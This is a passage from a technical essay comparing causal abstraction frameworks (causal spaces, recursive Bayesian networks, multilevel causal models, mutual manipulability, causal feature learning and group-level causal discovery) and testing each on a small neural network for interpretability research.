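The components of a causal space need not be independent. In one of the paper's examples, ice cream sales and shark attacks are strongly dependent, but the kernels specify that setting either one does not affect the other. A causal graph would have to include their common causes, such as hot weather. Causal spaces can therefore treat neighbouring pixels or words as separate components without specifying what makes them dependent. Neither a Bayes net nor a factored space allows this.

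We can build a causal space for the small network with x, y, z, the three hidden units, o and d as components. The structural equations determine its 256 kernels, one for each subset of the eight components. The kernel for do(h1 = 1) leaves x unchanged and sets o to 1 + h2 + h3. Park and colleagues show that every acyclic structural causal model determines a unique causal space in this way. They also accept that causal spaces are harder to interpret than existing frameworks, which they expect to remain more useful in most situations. If we know a network's equations, the kernels add no information about interventions.

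S can't be another component, because there would then have to be a kernel for setting H to (0, 0) and S to 2. By the second axiom, the result would be a state with both values, which is impossible. Park and colleagues restrict interventions to separate components for this kind of reason. If someone makes a die certain to land on six, the other five outcomes become impossible by logic, not as a causal effect.

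S is still a function of the components, so events such as S = 2 have probabilities, and interventions on the units can change them. For example, do(h1 = 1) raises the probability of S = 2 from one quarter to one half. By the paper's definition, h1 therefore has a causal effect on S in the same sense as it has one on o. In a causal space, then, S cannot be set separately, but a part can still be a cause of the whole. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* defines effects for single events first and builds up from there, much as probability theory does with independence.

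To perform do(S = 1), a researcher has to draw (h1, h2) from some distribution Q over (0, 1) and (1, 0). The output o equals 1 + z whatever Q is, but d equals 1 with the probability that Q assigns to (1, 0). A model with constraints returns both realisers without probabilities. A causal space returns probabilities once the researcher has chosen Q, but it doesn't help with that choice.

### Mapping one causal space to another

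A separate high-level space can have S as a component. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) defines when such a space correctly summarizes a detailed one. A map ρ assigns each low-level component to a high-level one, and another map translates the values. The translated probabilities must match those of the high-level space, both without intervention and after any intervention on whole groups of components that ρ maps together.

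The main example is similar to the small network, with equations Y1 = 3X1 + X2 + U1 and Y2 = X2 + U2, where X1, X2, U1 and U2 are independent normal variables. The summary keeps X = X1 + X2 and Y = Y1 + 2Y2. Substituting the equations into Y gives Y = 3X1 + 3X2 + U1 + 2U2, so X1 and X2 affect Y only through their sum, and X summarises them correctly. In the same way, a space with h1, h2, z and o has a correct summary with S, z and o. As with exact transformations, the summary fails if both spaces also contain d.

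Buchholz and colleagues prove that, if the maps are deterministic and reach every high-level state and component, at most one high-level causal space can be correct. Once a researcher has decided that h1 and h2 make up S, they therefore can't also choose how S affects o. But the proof doesn't narrow the choice of maps, which is what led to the competing explanations of a network. Since ρ assigns each component to only one group, the groups can't overlap, just as they can't in constructive abstraction.

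The paper claims an advantage over exact transformations, in which a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between two models. I don't think the claim holds for causal spaces built from networks. In the earlier example, the output e is 1 when exactly one of h1 and h3 is on. If the inputs are fair and ρ puts h3 in the same group as e, a summary in which e is a coin toss that h1 doesn't affect still qualifies. It qualifies because the kernel for setting h1 averages over h3, and the average is one half whether h1 is 0 or 1.

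Buchholz and colleagues also mention the opposite direction, from a summary variable to a more detailed description. They say it would need a somewhat different framework, and they leave it aside because they expect it to be of limited use. Interpretability researchers need this direction whenever they intervene on S.

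## Nested Bayesian networks for mechanisms

Philosophers of biology and neuroscience have long worked from a summary to its details, the direction that Buchholz and colleagues set aside. To explain how a worm backs away when something touches its head, a biologist starts with the behaviour of the whole animal and looks for the parts responsible, what each part does and how they fit together. Philosophers call such an organised set of parts a mechanism, and they use "constitution" for the relation between the parts and the behaviour of the whole. Parts often have parts of their own, so a causal model of a mechanism needs a way to represent them in more detail. Recursive Bayesian networks do this by expanding a variable into a network of its own, and multilevel causal models do it by expanding an arrow. No published work appears to apply either kind of model to a neural network.

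### Variables with networks inside

In a recursive Bayesian network, the values of a variable can themselves be Bayesian networks. Jon Williamson and Dov Gabbay devised these networks in 2005 for causal claims about causal claims, such as "the fact that smoking causes cancer led to restrictions on tobacco advertising". *Models for Prediction, Explanation and Control* (Casini, Illari and colleagues, 2011) applies them to mechanisms.

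Their simplest example has two variables at the top level. The state of a cell's mechanism for responding to DNA damage affects whether a patient survives for five years. Survival is a simple variable, with the values yes and no. The mechanism is a network variable, and each of its two values is a small network containing the variables "damage" and "response". An arrow runs from damage to response in the network for a working mechanism, but not in the network for a broken one.

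In a larger example, age and family history affect "DNA condition", which affects survival. The two values of DNA condition are networks of seven molecular variables that describe how a damaged cell kills itself. In a healthy cell, the protein p53 raises the level of another protein, Apaf1, which helps start this process. The network for a cancerous cell lacks the arrow from p53 to Apaf1.

A network variable is the direct superior of the variables inside it, and they are its direct inferiors. Casini and colleagues require these models to satisfy the recursive causal Markov condition:

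*Each variable is independent of all variables that are neither its effects nor its inferiors, given its direct causes and its direct superiors.*

The variables inside a network variable can affect the rest of the model only through that variable. So once the DNA condition is known, the molecular variables carry no further information about the patient's age or survival.

To calculate probabilities, the modeller fixes each network variable at one of its values and draws an ordinary Bayes net, with extra arrows from the network variable to its inferiors. Casini and colleagues call the resulting net a flattening. The extra arrows represent constitution, not causation, and they point downwards only because the opposite direction would imply the wrong independences. Together, the flattenings determine one probability distribution over both levels.

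Suppose the mechanism works in half of all patients. When it works, cells respond in 60 per cent of patients, and the survival rate is 80 per cent. When it is broken, these rates are 20 and 40 per cent. Overall, 60 per cent of patients survive. Among those whose cells respond, three quarters have a working mechanism, so 70 per cent survive.

To predict what happens if a doctor forces the response, Casini and colleagues delete the arrow from damage to response and then calculate the probability of survival given the response. They add that a doctor would rarely want this, because it would make healthy cells kill themselves too. A better intervention would repair the mechanism, which means setting the network variable to "working". In the example, 80 per cent of patients would then survive.

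Some systems fit the recursive condition badly. The temperature of a body of air depends on the kinetic energy of its molecules, and its overall velocity depends on their individual velocities. But a molecule's kinetic energy is a function of its velocity, so each high-level variable carries information about the molecular variables that the other depends on. A modeller can make both high-level variables superiors of all the molecular ones, but when every high-level variable is a superior of every low-level one, the condition is trivially true and the model is of little use. Recursive networks suit systems such as a toilet, where the valve affects the flush only through the water level in the cistern.

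### Arrows with networks inside

*A Formal Framework for Representing Mechanisms?* (Gebharter 2014) uses a water dispenser to criticise recursive networks. The dispenser normally gives cold water, but pressing a button makes the water come out close to room temperature. In the recursive version, the room temperature and the button affect a regulation unit, which affects the water temperature. The unit is a network variable containing a sensor and a heater, and the heater responds to the sensor in only one of the unit's two states.

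This graph has no arrow from the room to the sensor or from the heater to the water. It therefore doesn't explain why the room temperature stops mattering when nobody presses the button, or show that warming the sensor would warm the water.

Interventions on parts cause a more serious problem. Modelers often represent an intervention by adding a variable with an arrow into its target, here the sensor. But the flattening already has an arrow from the regulation unit into the sensor, so the sensor becomes a collider between the intervention and the unit. D-separation then implies that the intervention has no effect on anything at the top level. Biologists regularly change a part to see what happens to the whole, so a model of mechanisms has to allow such effects.

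Gebharter's alternative starts with a detailed causal model and leaves variables out. A higher-level model is a restriction of a lower-level one if:

- Its variables are some but not all of the lower-level variables.
- Its probabilities are the ones that the lower-level model gives for those variables.
- It has an arrow X → Y whenever a directed path from X to Y in the lower-level model passes only through omitted variables.
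- It has a two-headed arrow X ↔ Y whenever they have an omitted common cause that reaches both through omitted variables.
- It has no other arrows.

A multilevel causal model is a collection of causal models that are all restrictions of a single lowest-level model, which must satisfy the Markov condition. The higher-level models can violate this condition because they may leave out common causes.

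For the dispenser, the higher-level model has arrows from the room temperature and the button to the water temperature. The lower-level model replaces these with a path from the room temperature through the sensor and the heater to the water temperature, plus an arrow from the button to the heater. In this model, an intervention on the sensor can also affect the water temperature. If nobody presses the button, the heater stays at a fixed setting, which blocks the only path from the room temperature to the water temperature.

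### Casini's defence

Casini (2016), in *How to Model Mechanistic Hierarchies*, argues that opening arrows doesn't decompose anything. In the dispenser, the sensor and heater are intermediate steps between the room temperature and the water temperature, so listing them only gives a more detailed version of an ordinary causal explanation. Cell growth and cell division, by contrast, make up the cancerous state of a tissue. Casini also points out that the definition of a restriction is very permissive. In one of Gebharter's abstract examples, the lower-level model differs from the one above it only by an extra, unconnected variable, which hardly shows how the higher level works.

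Gebharter and Marie Kaiser had informally proposed a stricter version. When a modeller opens an arrow from X to Y, the structure inside must contain a causal path from at least one part of X to at least one part of Y. Their example is the regulation of fatty acids in rapeseed, where a product binds to an enzyme and thereby switches it off. Opening that arrow reveals changes at particular sites on the enzyme. Casini agrees that this requirement removes the strangest cases, but objects that the links between parts and wholes then have no probabilistic properties of their own, unlike those in a recursive network.

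Another complaint was that nobody can tell when the recursive condition holds. Casini replies that it is an assumption to test in each case, like the ordinary Markov condition. For example, if a growth factor also affects survival through another mechanism, the modeller needs another network variable. He suggests that a property belongs to a higher level if it helps explain different things than the properties of its parts do, and if scientists can observe or change it by different means. A surgeon, for instance, can replace a cancerous tissue without knowing anything about its growth factors.

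Casini says that the effects of an intervention can pass up the arrows of constitution as well as down. Changing a part makes a difference to the whole, which then causes a difference elsewhere at the top level. Craver and Bechtel had argued in 2007 that all talk of causation between levels can be understood this way, as constitution between levels combined with causation within one. Casini also rejects adding an intervention variable, because everything at a lower level of a recursive network must be part of something above it, and says the modeller should set the part's value directly instead.

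### Forcing a part and observing it

Gebharter (2016), in *Another Problem with RBN Models of Mechanisms*, shows that the calculation behind this reply is faulty. The method deletes the causal arrows into the part but keeps the arrow from the network variable, since otherwise the intervention couldn't affect the top level. It then treats the part's new value as an observation. In the medical example, this gives a survival probability of (0.24 + 0.04)/0.4, or 70 per cent, the same as the rate among patients whose cells respond without help. The calculation raises the probability of a working mechanism from 50 to 75 per cent because it treats the response as evidence of one.

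In this calculation, setting a part changes the probability of the whole, which may seem reasonable, but it also changes the probabilities of variables that the part does not affect. For example, if exposure to a toxin sometimes breaks the mechanism, forcing the response makes past exposure less likely. In Gebharter's own example, an input affects a mechanism, which affects an output. Inside the mechanism, A affects B, and both B and D affect C. Setting B changes the probabilities of its cause A, the unrelated part D and the input.

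Gebharter considers deleting more arrows, including those from the mechanism to A and D and the one from the input to the mechanism. Setting B then has no effect on A, D or the input. But after B has been set, learning the value of A or the input no longer gives any information about the state of the mechanism, which is also wrong. If a value of A is common in one state of the mechanism and rare in the others, observing it should still be evidence for that state.

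A recursive network can make wrong predictions even if it is used only to predict a mechanism's output. This happens when the mechanism and its output have a common cause, because evidence from B reaches the output through that cause as well as through the mechanism. Holding the common cause fixed would avoid the error, but a surgeon who can change only one molecular variable wants to know how many patients will survive, whatever values the other causes take.

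The argument assumes faithfulness, and Gebharter thinks exceptions that avoid the problem need very specific probabilities. This objection seems decisive against using recursive networks to predict the effects of changing a part. It does not affect their use for ordinary prediction, as in the five-level model of consciousness.

### Opening the small network

Casini and Gebharter do not discuss neural networks, so the following test of their definitions on the small network does not come from their papers.

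Multilevel causal models can easily represent the units. The higher-level model has x, y, z and o, with an arrow to o from each input. Expanding the arrow from x to o reveals h1, and expanding the other two reveals h2 and h3. Circuit researchers do much the same, but a circuit omits connections that have little effect, whereas a restriction must keep every path and reproduce the probabilities exactly.

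This scheme can't accommodate S, because every variable in a higher-level model must already be in the lower-level one. If we add S to the units, with arrows from h1 and h2 and an arrow to o, we get the earlier chain, in which setting S to 2 can leave both units off. Restriction corresponds to marginalisation, one of the three steps in building a causal abstraction, and doesn't merge variables or values.

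In a recursive network, S can be a network variable with an arrow to o, and z can be another cause of o. The values 0, 1 and 2 of S are then networks containing h1 and h2. For S = 0 and S = 2, the units have fixed values. For S = 1, exactly one unit is on, so each unit's value determines the other's. The network inside S = 1 must therefore have an arrow between h1 and h2, for example h1 → h2, although neither unit affects the other. Without an arrow, the network would give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of one quarter each, even though h1 + h2 must equal 1.

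The recursive condition holds between the units and o, but it fails if x and y are included as causes of S, because x still determines h1 when S = 1. It also fails if d is a top-level output, because S and d are both functions of the same two units. The temperature and velocity of air create the same difficulty. Moving d inside the network variable restores the condition, but then an output of the network counts as part of S.

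The recursive network does give a sensible answer for do(S = 1), which is that (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability one half. Unlike a model with constraints, it weights the realisers by how often they occur in normal runs. Interventions on the units go less well:

| Intervention | Quantity | Small network | Recursive network with h1 → h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(h1 = 1) | Probability that h2 is on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
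| do(h2 = 1) | Probability that h1 is on | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| do(h2 = 1) | Probability that both are on but S = 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, the method deletes the arrow h1 → h2, so h1 becomes random even when S = 1. If the arrow ran from h2 to h1 instead, the errors would appear under do(h1 = 1). The predictions depend on the direction of an arrow that corresponds to nothing in the network. They are wrong even though the distribution isn't faithful, so Gebharter's problem can arise without the faithfulness assumption.

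A flattening is also an ordinary Bayes net, so the intersection axiom still applies. This flattening implies that the units are independent of o given S and z, but it does not imply that S is independent of o given the units and z.

### Mutual manipulability

Both classes of model take for granted that someone already knows which parts belong to which whole. Carl Craver proposed an experimental test for this in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, examines along with its successors. According to Craver's test, called mutual manipulability, the activity of a component is constitutively relevant to the activity of a system if:

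- The component is part of the system.
- Some ideal intervention on the component's activity changes the system's activity.
- Some ideal intervention on the system's activity changes the component's activity.

In a bottom-up experiment on the worm, a researcher might silence a neuron and see whether the worm still backs away. In a top-down experiment, the researcher would make the worm back away and record the neuron's activity.

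The word "ideal" causes trouble because, as in the exclusion argument, nobody can change the activity of the whole while holding all its parts fixed. A top-down experiment is therefore not an intervention in Woodward's original sense. It is "fat-handed", meaning that it changes the whole and at least one part at the same time. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, add that combining Craver's test with Woodward's theory makes constitution a form of causation, which Craver wanted to avoid. They suggest that if there is no way to change the whole without also changing some of its supposed parts, this fat-handedness is indirect evidence that the parts make up the whole.

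In 2020, Baumgartner, Casini and Beate Krickel turned this idea into a more precise test. They look for an intervention that directly changes only one activity at each lower level and changes the whole at the same moment. If the altered activity is also a part of the whole in space and time, it is a constituent. By this test, h1 is a constituent of S in the small network. On the input (0, 0, 0), do(h1 = 1) changes no other hidden unit and raises S to 1 with no further computation. The output o rises to 1 only at the next step, so h1 is a cause of o and not a part of it.

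Kistler objects that biological mechanisms rarely meet these conditions, because their parts typically act in chains or in parallel. He also thinks that having to detect several activities at once doesn't fit how scientists work. These objections are weaker for neural networks, where a researcher can change a single unit and record the whole layer.

### Constitution as being in between

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, instead replace mutual manipulability with matched interlevel experiments. A top-down experiment triggers the input of a mechanism and shows that the input affects the part. A bottom-up experiment changes the part and shows that the part affects the output. Together, the experiments show that the part lies causally between the input and the output, which is what Craver and colleagues take constitutive relevance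 to be. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already argued that many relations between levels are causal on a view of this kind.

The new theory no longer requires anyone to intervene on a whole while holding its parts fixed. But Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that it gives up the non-causal explanatory relation Craver originally wanted. They add that it provides no way to show that something is not a constituent, and that Craver and colleagues don't distinguish three possible meanings of "causally between". They believe a non-causal account of constitution is still possible.

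Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, accepts the reduction and concludes that a separate concept of constitution is unnecessary. Her main evidence comes from experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. The experiments that meet the requirements of the 2021 theory consistently show that one thing mediates the effect of another, and their results make sense without the concept of constitution. In her view, research on mechanisms succeeds because it uses sophisticated methods to study complicated causal structures on several scales.

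This reduction would leave out q in the rotated network, where p = S + z, q = S − z and o = p. Since q has no effect on the output, it is not causally between the inputs and o, and a circuit for o would omit it. But S = (p + q)/2, so changing q changes S, and raising S from 0 to 2 with z fixed at 1 changes q from −1 to 1. So q passes the test of mutual manipulability for S, provided that the experimenter may let the units change along with S. None of these philosophers discusses such a case. Causal betweenness identifies the working parts of the network, which need not include every unit that mutual manipulability identifies as encoding the sum.

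Şerban's conclusion therefore seems reasonable for circuits, where researchers want to know which components carry an effect from the prompt to the answer. It is less convincing for high-level variables. In the original small network, h1, h2 and S all lie between the inputs and o, but that alone doesn't show that S is the sum of the two units.

### Constitution in the graph

If constitution behaves like causation, a modeller could draw it as an arrow. Gebharter (2017), in *Uncovering constitutive relevance relations in mechanisms*, defends this approach and explores whether PC, a well-known causal discovery algorithm that works by deleting lines from a graph, could also discover which parts constitute a whole.

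Gebharter claimed that, under certain restrictions, sets containing both causes and constituents satisfy the assumptions of the PC algorithm. *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* (Casini and Baumgartner, 2020) replies that his approach treats constitution as a deterministic kind of direct causation, and that its problems arise because mechanisms often violate the algorithm's assumptions.

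The small network is a clear violation. When run on the pair of units H, their sum S and the output o, PC deletes the lines from both H and S to o, as shown earlier. It keeps the line between H and S, so it finds the constitution relation but loses the causes of o. Drawing H → S by hand brings back the earlier problem with do(S = 2).

Kistler keeps the two relations separate. He argues that experiments directly reveal only causal relations, including those that people describe as tests of constitution. But these causal relations can involve variables at different levels. He therefore proposes to build a model in two steps:

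1. For each possible constituent, researchers construct a purely causal model from top-down and bottom-up experiments that change or measure it in a way specific to its level.
2. They merge these models into one that contains both causal and constitutive relations, using what they know about each variable and about where and when the activities take place.

He also argues that the 2021 theory leads to a paradox. If constitution is only causal betweenness, there are no levels, only chains of causes at some fundamental level, and it is doubtful whether such a level exists or causation applies to it.

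For the small network, the first step could produce the models x → h1 → o, y → h2 → o and x → S ← y with S → o. The units h1 and h2 have their values at the same point in the computation as S, and S depends on no other activations. So in the merged graph, the lines between these units and S would stand for constitution, and all other lines would be causal arrows.

This correctly separates causes from parts without requiring the false arrow between h1 and h2. But the same lines would also be correct if the high-level variable were "at least one of h1 and h2 is on", so an equation or a constraint is needed to specify that S is their sum.

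## Models that derive high-level variables from low-level effects

In most of the approaches so far, someone has to think of a high-level variable before a model can include it. Causal feature learning instead measures the effects of low-level states and computes the high-level variable from those effects.

### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, consider a system with a detailed input I, such as an image, and a detailed output J, such as a recording from many neurons. An experimenter sets the input to a state i, written man(i), and measures how likely each output state becomes. The states then form groups by two rules:

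- Input states i₁ and i₂ belong together if P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every output state j.
- Output states j₁ and j₂ belong together if P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every input state i.

The groups of input states are the values of a new variable C, the fundamental cause, and the groups of output states are the values of E, the fundamental effect. To perform do(C = c), the experimenter sets the input I to any state in group c, since all states in a group have the same effect on the output J. Chalupka and colleagues prove that C and E are the coarsest variables that keep all the information about how I affects J.

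They illustrate the method with a simulation of 100 biological neurons that respond to images. An image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a single joint pulse with probability 0.8. A vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The two mechanisms work independently, which gives these probabilities:

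| Image | No response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Pulse and rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both bars | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The other half of the neurons do not respond to the image, and half of the time they fire in a rhythm unrelated to it. An algorithm that sorted the recordings only by similarity would treat this rhythm as a major difference. The algorithm in the paper estimates how likely each recording is after each image, clusters images with similar effects and recordings with similar causes, and then merges clusters that behave alike. From 10,000 images, it recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response, and it ignored the rhythm. The test was favourable because the images contained each combination of bars equally often, and only someone who already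 knew the relevant features could have designed such a set.

### Coarser variables for part of the effect

A researcher may care about only part of the effect, such as the pulse. Let C̄ and Ē be coarser versions of C and E. C̄ is a subsidiary cause of Ē if it meets two conditions:

- All values of C that C̄ merges give Ē the same probabilities.
- Different values of C̄ give Ē different probabilities.

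The presence of a horizontal bar is a subsidiary cause of the pulse. The presence of a vertical bar is not, because the probability of a pulse in an image with a vertical bar is 0 or 0.8, depending on whether there is also a horizontal one. Chalupka and colleagues call this an ambiguous manipulation, the term Spirtes and Scheines used for total cholesterol. The second condition removes distinctions that are pointless when only the pulse matters, such as whether an image with a horizontal bar also has a vertical one.

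Almost no possible systems have subsidiary causes. Chalupka and colleagues take their presence as a strong sign that separate physical mechanisms are at work. Finding them takes a lot of computation because the algorithm tries every way of merging the values of E. There are 15 ways to group four values and thousands of ways to group eight.

### The small network

In the small network, let the units h1 and h2 be the detailed input and let z vary at random. Setting the units to (0, 1) makes o equal to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and so does setting them to (1, 0). The states (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have a different effect. Grouping by effect on o therefore gives three groups, which are exactly the values of S. The result changes with the outputs and the units that the researcher includes:

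| Units | Outputs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | o | 3, the values of S |
| h1 and h2 | d | 3, the values of d |
| h1 and h2 | o and d | 4, every state on its own |
| h1, h2 and h3 | o | 4, the values of h1 + h2 + h3 |

If both outputs matter, no coarser variable keeps all the information, so the high-level description depends on the effect someone wants to explain.

The last row is worrying for interpretability because, given all three hidden units, the method returns their total, which is the output, rather than S. It finds S only if someone has already separated h1 and h2 from h3. If they separate h2 and h3 from h1 instead, it finds T = y + z, the alternative variable that fitted the network equally well. So researchers no longer have to guess how to merge values, but they still have to choose which units to study.

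The rule for grouping outputs is also flawed because the groups depend on the distribution of z. When the researcher sets the units to (0, 0), d is 0 and o is 0 or 1 with equal probability. No other setting produces these two outcomes, so the rule merges them. If z were 1 in 90 per cent of runs, they would have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the rule would separate them. In both cases the two outcomes carry the same information about the units. Yet S counts as a subsidiary cause of o only when z is uneven, because o is not a function of E when z is fair. Merging outcomes whose probabilities are always in the same ratio would make the groups independent of such noise.

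Real activations rarely have exactly equal effects. If the weight from h1 to o were 1.1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would fall into different groups. The algorithm therefore has to merge states with similar effects, and someone has to decide how similar those effects must be. Chalupka and colleagues accept that the fundamental cause may be hardly coarser than the original states.

Recorded data can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose z tended to equal x. In normal runs, the state (1, 0) would then occur with higher values of o than (0, 1), so a researcher who only observed the network would put the two states in separate groups. Setting the units by hand shows that the two states have the same effect. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptions of measure zero, groups based on observation may separate states with the same effect but never merge states with different effects.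 One experiment per observed group is then enough to find which groups to merge. Exact relations in the data can produce the exceptions. If z always equalled 1 − x, an output h1 + h3 would be 1 in every normal run, and observation would not reveal the effect of h1.

Moritz Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues apply a similar approach to nervous systems and call it neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modelling. They treat cognitive states as groups of neuronal states that preserve both the effects on behaviour and how one state leads to the next. They have learned such states from recordings of the nematode *C. elegans*. Preserving how states lead to one another would also matter in a recurrent network, where two states can produce the same output now but different outputs later.

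### Computing the high-level equations

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2023) start with chosen clusters, as in constructive abstraction, and compute the high-level equations from them. The researcher decides which low-level variables to cluster and which of their values to merge. For example, a nutrition study could cluster the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish (C, F and P) and merge all combinations with the same number of calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. Xia and Bareinboim stress that the nutrients constitute the calories rather than cause them.

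The choice has to satisfy the *abstract invariance condition*. If two low-level states translate to the same high-level state, applying the low-level equations to each must give results that also translate to the same high-level value, whatever values the exogenous variables take. One can then derive the high-level equation by taking any low-level state that translates to the given high-level state, applying the low-level equations and translating the result. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model can match the low-level one on all observations, interventions and counterfactuals exactly when the low-level model, or one equivalent to it in these three respects, satisfies the condition.

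In the small network, S satisfies the invariance condition only if the model leaves out d. Total cholesterol fails in the same way in the paper's version of that example. There, HDL and LDL are each high or low, and the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. The difference LDL − HDL satisfies the condition, but two of its three values give the same probability of disease. Causal feature learning would merge those two because it looks for the coarsest variable, whereas the invariance condition only determines whether a proposed variable is acceptable.

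Xia and Bareinboim use neural networks as a method, not as the system under study. When the low-level equations are unknown, they train neural networks to serve as the equations of the high-level model. Data from normal conditions cannot determine these equations without further assumptions. In one example, 85 per cent of the patients who took both doses of a drug recovered, but only 50 per cent would recover if everyone took both doses, because wealthy patients are both more likely to take the drug and more likely to benefit. Two high-level models that leave out wealth fit the data equally well but predict recovery rates of 95 and 29 per cent if everyone takes both doses. A model that includes wealth and has the right causal graph predicts the correct rate of 50 per cent from the data.

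A researcher can test the invariance condition directly on a trained network, at least on a sample of states. Xia and Bareinboim prove that when the low-level equations are unknown, merging no values is the only choice guaranteed to satisfy the condition.

### Graphs over groups of variables

A more cautious option is to group variables without merging any of their values, as in the pair H = (h1, h2). Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables*, draw an arrow from one group to another if any variable in the first has an arrow to a variable in the second. They ask whether the Markov condition and faithfulness carry over from the variables to the groups.

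The Markov condition still holds when a researcher combines individual variables into groups. Every path between individual variables follows a path between groups, and any set of groups that blocks the group path also blocks the variable path. The researcher can therefore rely on every independence that the group graph implies.

Faithfulness can fail for the group graph. Suppose the small network had another output, c, that copied h2. The group graph would then contain x → H → c, so faithfulness would require x and c to be dependent. But they are independent, because x affects only h1 and c depends only on h2. They would still be independent if every step had occasional random errors, and in that case faithfulness could hold for all the individual variables but fail for the groups.

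Wahl and colleagues prove that grouping variables preserves faithfulness if each group is connected enough internally for effects entering it to reach the members that pass effects on. The same member may both receive effects and pass them on. In a fully connected network, every unit receives arrows from the whole previous layer and sends arrows to the whole next one, so groups of units within a layer meet the conditions on the graph. The theorem still doesn't apply, because it also assumes faithfulness for the individual units, which exact equations violate. Circuits are sparser than full networks, so merging their nodes into groups is more likely to suggest dependences that don't exist. Wahl and colleagues cite simulations by earlier researchers that also found failures mostly in sparse graphs.

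A weaker property, adjacency faithfulness, does carry over. It requires that two variables joined by an arrow stay dependent whichever other variables are conditioned on. A conservative variant of the PC algorithm needs only this property and the Markov condition, provided the group graph has no cycles.

Scientists often replace a group of variables with one number, such as its average. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* that the causal graph over such numbers may not match the one over the groups. In the small network, once H is known, x gives no further information about d. But if we know only that S = 1, x determines d. An algorithm that used S in place of H would therefore find a dependence between x and d that H fully accounts for.

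Another common summary is the first principal component, the direction in which a group varies most. Ninad and colleagues point out that a different direction may carry the causal effect. In the small network, h1 and h2 vary equally and independently, so the variance is the same in every direction and this method gives no basis for choosing S over d. Ninad and colleagues propose scores for how well a summary preserves the relevant independences, and a procedure that adjusts the summary until its score is good enough. They still assume that meaningful groups have already been chosen.

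### Learning the groups from activations

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn both the groups and the high-level model from low-level measurements. They assume that a small number of unobserved factors carry all the effects among many low-level variables. Each factor is a function of some variables and affects others. A table A records the arrows among the n low-level variables, with a 1 where there is an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ and a 0 elsewhere. The low-rank assumption is that m factors are enough to account for all of them, where m is smaller than n:

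Aᵢⱼ = 1 if and only if Xᵢ → Zₖ → Xⱼ for some factor Zₖ

If a system has this form, the factors and the equations between them are a uniform transformation of the low-level model, in Beckers and Halpern's sense. A low-level variable may belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction does not allow.

Recovering the factors from data requires stronger assumptions. The low-level variables must satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness, with no common cause left out. Each factor must depend on at least two variables and have two "anchors": one variable that feeds into that factor alone and one that only that factor affects. The data then determine the factors' connections, apart from the order of the factors. If each factor is also a weighted sum of the variables it depends on, its values are determined up to scale and an added constant. Otherwise, any invertible relabelling of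 its values fits the data equally well.

The small network shows how restrictive these assumptions are, since S cannot be recovered with or without d. The arrows from h1, h2 and h3 to o need only one factor, the total of all three units. Adding d makes two factors necessary, but no pair that accounts for the arrows has all the required anchors.

Saulus and colleagues first tested their algorithm on artificial systems with known factors. Where the equations into or out of the factors were linear, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. As a baseline, they also applied random rotations to the true factors, which preserved the information but mixed the factors together. In one setting with 64 variables and six factors, the correlation with the true factors was 0.93 for the learned factors and 0.69 for the mixed ones. In a harder setting with 16 variables, the correlations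 were 0.73 and 0.68, a difference well within the variation between systems.

They then trained five networks to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 units. The natural method is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3 and combine the answers. The algorithm learned three factors from the 96 hidden activations without being told about these concepts. The factors matched the expected concepts with an average score of 0.72 on a measure of dependence from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The correlations for divisibility by 6 and by 3 were lower, at 0.55 and 0.32.

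Comparison with irrelevant concepts is a weak test, because a factor that recorded only the network's final answer would pass it. That answer, divisibility by 6, has a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 2, about 0.63 with divisibility by 3, and almost none with divisibility by 7. The result for divisibility by 2 is well above 0.45, which is good evidence that the networks represent that concept separately, but the result for divisibility by 3 is below 0.63. Saulus and colleagues suggest that a low score might also mean that a network uses a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only up to one million.

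The theorems about recovering factors don't cover this experiment, because the units compute exact functions, which violates faithfulness, and the 96 activations don't include the digits of the number, which are common causes of the first layer. The researcher also has to supply the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues leave open what happens if that count is wrong.

More importantly, they did not intervene on the learned factors to check whether the network's answers change as the high-level model predicts. The scores show that the factors carry information about the concepts, but not that the network uses the factors. An interchange intervention could test this by replacing the factor for divisibility by 2 in a run on 9 with its value from a run on 8. Neither number is divisible by 6, but 9 is divisible by 3, so if the network uses the factor, it should now classify 9 as divisible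 by 6.

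## How neural networks differ from the layered mechanisms these models describe

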